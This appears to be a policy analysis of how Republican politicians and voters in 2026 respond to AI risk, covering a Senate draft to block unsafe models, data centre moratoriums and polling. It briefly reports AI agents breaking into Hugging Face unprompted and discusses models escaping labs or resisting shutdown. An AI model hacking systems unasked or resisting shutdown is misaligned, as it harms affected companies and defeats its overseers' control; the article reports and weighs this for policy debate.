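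Now he learns that agents broke into another company although nobody had told them to. He thinks there was a 50 per cent chance of such an incident if agents are dangerous and a 5 per cent chance if they are not. His estimate of the probability that agents are dangerous should rise to about 56 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why a sceptic can ignore Amodei's essay and still has to explain the attack on Hugging Face. The company disclosed it five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

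Cruz treats the companies' warnings about AI as a request for a favour. Hawley distrusts the companies at least as much, but he treats the warnings as an admission and wants to use it against them. This also helps explain why he likes liability so much. A senator who suspects that the danger is invented can still vote to make companies pay for damage, since they would pay little if their products were harmless. A senator who believes in the danger can vote for it too. Licensing is harder for the doubters to accept, because it would impose costs even if the companies had invented the danger.

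The White House gave Republicans another reason for disbelief by claiming that effective altruists were behind the alarm. In The American Conservative, a magazine sympathetic to the populists, Nicastro called effective altruism a "boogeyman" that officials could blame for any doubts about unrestrained AI. He took Coxon and Hubinger seriously and harshly criticized the president, so suspicion of Silicon Valley did not always lead conservatives to dismiss its defectors.

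### Bannon and Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly

The day after Trump's posts, Bannon shared a stage in Washington with Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March, organised the event, called the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders said that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" and that Congress had been asleep under both parties. He called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing". Bannon spoke after him and said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", according to Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*.

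Bannon could have made that remark about banks or railways, and it is the part of his speech that Sanders could most easily have given. The two men shared a hostility to powerful companies at least as much as a fear of AI. Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, describe Sanders's and Bannon's policy proposals as far apart.

They disagreed most about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. He wanted to cut China off from all American technology, including chips, whether sold legally or smuggled.

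Someone who fears loss of control could support either plan. A system that escapes from a laboratory in Beijing could do as much harm as one that escapes in California, so Sanders is right that American rules alone cannot remove the risk. His treaty would need a way to detect countries training models in secret, because without one each side would suspect the other of cheating. Jim Banks of Indiana had rejected an arms control treaty in the spring for this reason.

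Bannon's quarantine does not depend on Chinese honesty. If it worked, it would also weaken the usual Republican objection to regulation, because with its main rival far behind, the United States could slow down without losing its lead. But it might not work for long, since China is developing its own chips. It would also give Beijing less reason to cooperate if an AI system did escape human control. If Bannon's order of priorities means that regulation at home has to wait until the quarantine is complete, American companies could go on as before for years.

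Trump took neither course. Later that month he agreed with Xi on a channel for handling AI incidents, which would help if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, but he then played it down. "Why would I want to do anything?" he said on 29 September, arguing that the United States was ahead.

Sanders planned to introduce a bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, to ban the development of superintelligence. Bannon would have had difficulty opposing the idea because he had signed the 2025 statement. A Republican senator would have found the bill much easier to ignore because of who was sponsoring it.

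### The Senate draft: power to block models in exchange for state laws

While Trump was denying that there was a problem, Senators Thune and Cruz were negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota. The bill was stronger in one respect than anything Hawley had introduced. Reuters described its terms on 11 September, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises them.

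1. Developers of the most advanced models would have a **duty of care**, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.
2. The government could **block the release** of certain models that it judged unsafe.
3. A company could **challenge** that decision in federal court.
4. The law would **override state AI laws**.

The senators had not published a text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. If the companies ran the tests alone, officials could block a model but would depend on its developer to tell them when to do so.

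Unlike Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate draft would let the government reject a model, which comes close to the approval that Humans First requested in May. The right to go to court would partly address the complaint that officials could use such a power against companies they disliked. Knott's fear for small competitors applies less to this draft than to most regulation, because the draft would cover only the most capable models. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models.

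It is uncertain whether the draft would address loss of control. Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. Those are mainly dangers of misuse, and a model could pass every test for them and still resist being shut down. Much would depend on how the final text defined a catastrophe.

The 2025 moratorium would have removed state laws without replacing them. This draft would add federal protections, but perhaps not for the same people. It would replace California's rule on reporting critical safety incidents at frontier developers with a federal power over the same models, which could well be an improvement. But it could also override Tennessee's protection for singers' voices, and a federal law on catastrophes would not help singers. Limiting the override to state laws on catastrophic risk would preserve Tennessee's protection.

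The populists' earlier statements suggest that they would split over the exchange. The power to block models would largely satisfy Bannon's demand for compulsory government approval. Hawley had opposed a bare moratorium but wanted Congress to act, so he might accept an override that came with strong federal rules and a right to sue. Blackburn had objected to overriding state laws before Congress passed its own protections, though the ones she wanted were for children and performers. Greene, who had left Congress, had argued that Washington should not take the power to regulate AI from the states at all. Governor Ron DeSantis and Mike Davis wanted to keep state laws against censorship, which a federal power to block dangerous models would not replace.

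A narrow version of this bargain should appeal to politicians who mainly fear losing control of AI, but those who mostly want to protect musicians, children or conservative speech would give up existing laws for help with a different problem.

### Electricity bills, data centres and the midterms

Kight and colleagues note that until September, most of the debate about AI in Washington and in Senate races was about data centres and their electricity use. A data centre that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. If a utility has to build power stations and lines for it, other customers may pay part of the cost.

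Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act in February 2026 to prevent this. It would require data centres to have their own power source and to disclose their current and future use of utilities. The same week the House adjourned without acting on frontier AI, it passed a separate bill on data centres' electricity costs. The Senate version, the Ratepayer Protection Act, came from Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican. The bill failed in the Senate, and Husted's office blamed the Democrats. Trump said he would have signed it.

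Republicans then suffered major losses in the November midterms, in swing states and some deeply Republican ones, and will lose their Senate majority in January. The following week, Hawley urged Republican senators to pass legislation while they still could, including a moratorium on data centres, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). A moratorium would temporarily stop the construction, approval or expansion of data centres.

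This moratorium would restrain companies, whereas the one Hawley had fought in 2025 would have restrained states. It also went well beyond the GRID Act, under which a company could build any number of data centres if it supplied the power.

Hawley's natural allies on a national halt were mostly on the left, where Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed one. Among Republicans, Roger Marshall of Kansas had said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums because people in his state were "on fire" about the issue. Husted wanted companies to cover their own costs. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted by Newsweek, thought Hawley had identified a real problem but called a nationwide moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response". He pointed out that support for making developers pay does not imply support for stopping construction.

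A halt on data centres could somewhat reduce the risk of losing control, because training and running frontier models takes enormous numbers of chips, and fewer new buildings would mean slower growth in computing power. People who want to slow AI down might support a halt for that reason alone. But the largest existing centres would keep working, and developers could use them more efficiently or build abroad. Trump predicted that they would build abroad, and Google had just announced that it would invest €13 billion in four Finnish sites. Trump claimed that American permits were the reason for Google's decision, but offered no evidence.

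The condition for ending a moratorium shows what the moratorium is meant to achieve. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, wanted a statewide moratorium that would exempt projects if they did not raise bills, pollute, or rely on secret deals. A company could meet all of those conditions and then train a model that nobody could control. A moratorium meant to prevent loss of control would end when developers could show that they could shut their systems down. Hawley's earlier demands, that data centres supply their own power and protect local water, are much closer to Warnock's conditions than to this one.

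As of early December, Republicans have about four weeks of their Senate majority left. Both the GRID Act and the Risk Evaluation Act will lapse if they have not passed by then. Committee chairs come from the majority party, so Hawley will lose the chairmanship of the subcommittee he used to investigate OpenAI. Blackburn, a co-sponsor of the Risk Evaluation Act, is leaving the Senate.

The change may help that bill, because Cruz will no longer chair the commerce committee, where it has been stuck since 2025. Solender reported that Ted Lieu, the Democratic sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if his party won the House. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and many more to override a veto, so Hawley could have more influence on AI in the minority than he had in the majority. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating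 a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), relaying Politico, reported that Democrats had praised his call for liability at the September hearing. Some of his alliances with them on technology had weakened after he voted against certifying the 2020 election.

### How Republican voters' worries compare

Trump also called the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) cites mid-September polling in which 47 per cent of Republicans opposed data centres. That is less than a majority, but far too many Republicans for the backlash to be a Democratic hoax.

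The figure measures opposition to buildings, which a respondent could dislike for their noise, water use or effect on electricity bills without thinking about rogue agents. The Future of Life Institute asked about something closer to loss of control in the poll it released in May 2026, and 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing of AI before release. But testing could also look for biological weapons or harm to children, so the result does not show how many of those voters feared losing control of AI. The Hawley statement that did well in the Institute for Family Studies' survey was about work and human dignity.

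The polls also cannot show which worry is strongest, because the 47 per cent and 79 per cent figures come from different questions. Voters may support a policy without making it a priority. Someone who agrees with a pollster that the government should test frontier models may still choose a candidate because of the price of electricity.

What Congress did with each worry is a rough guide to what Republican politicians thought their voters cared about.

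| Worry | Main measure | How far it got | Would it make AI easier to control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Ratepayer Protection Act | The House passed a bill; the Senate version failed | No |
| Children | GUARD Act | The Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 | Only in some chatbots |
| Jobs | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Stayed in committee | No |
| Loss of control | Risk Evaluation Act | Stayed in committee | Possibly, by finding faults before release |

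Electricity and child safety did best as issues. People can recognize both problems without trusting an expert, since a household can read its own bill and a parent can describe what a chatbot said to a child. Republicans can also defend the remedies as ordinary fairness or criminal law, and Trump was willing to sign the electricity legislation.

Jobs are a harder issue. Almost everyone understands the fear of losing a job, but a worker who loses one often cannot tell whether AI, a weak economy or a bad manager was responsible. Republicans also disagree about the remedies, and one who wants companies to report layoffs may not want the government to prevent them.

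Loss of control is at the greatest disadvantage because it has not yet killed anyone and few people outside the industry can judge how likely it is. Voters must therefore rely on researchers and executives, whom populists have taught them to distrust and whom the president accused of spreading a hoax. The July attack helped because it had already happened. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist, told Politico that politicians who seized on AI would probably reach voters beyond their own base, but he meant AI's overall effects on the economy and daily life.

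A better poll would ask the same Republicans to rank all four worries. It would then ask whether they would want the government to block a model its makers could not reliably shut down, even if the delay reduced American companies' lead over China. Thune, Ernst and Trump keep raising this trade-off, and a question that leaves it out will make support for regulation look firmer than it is.
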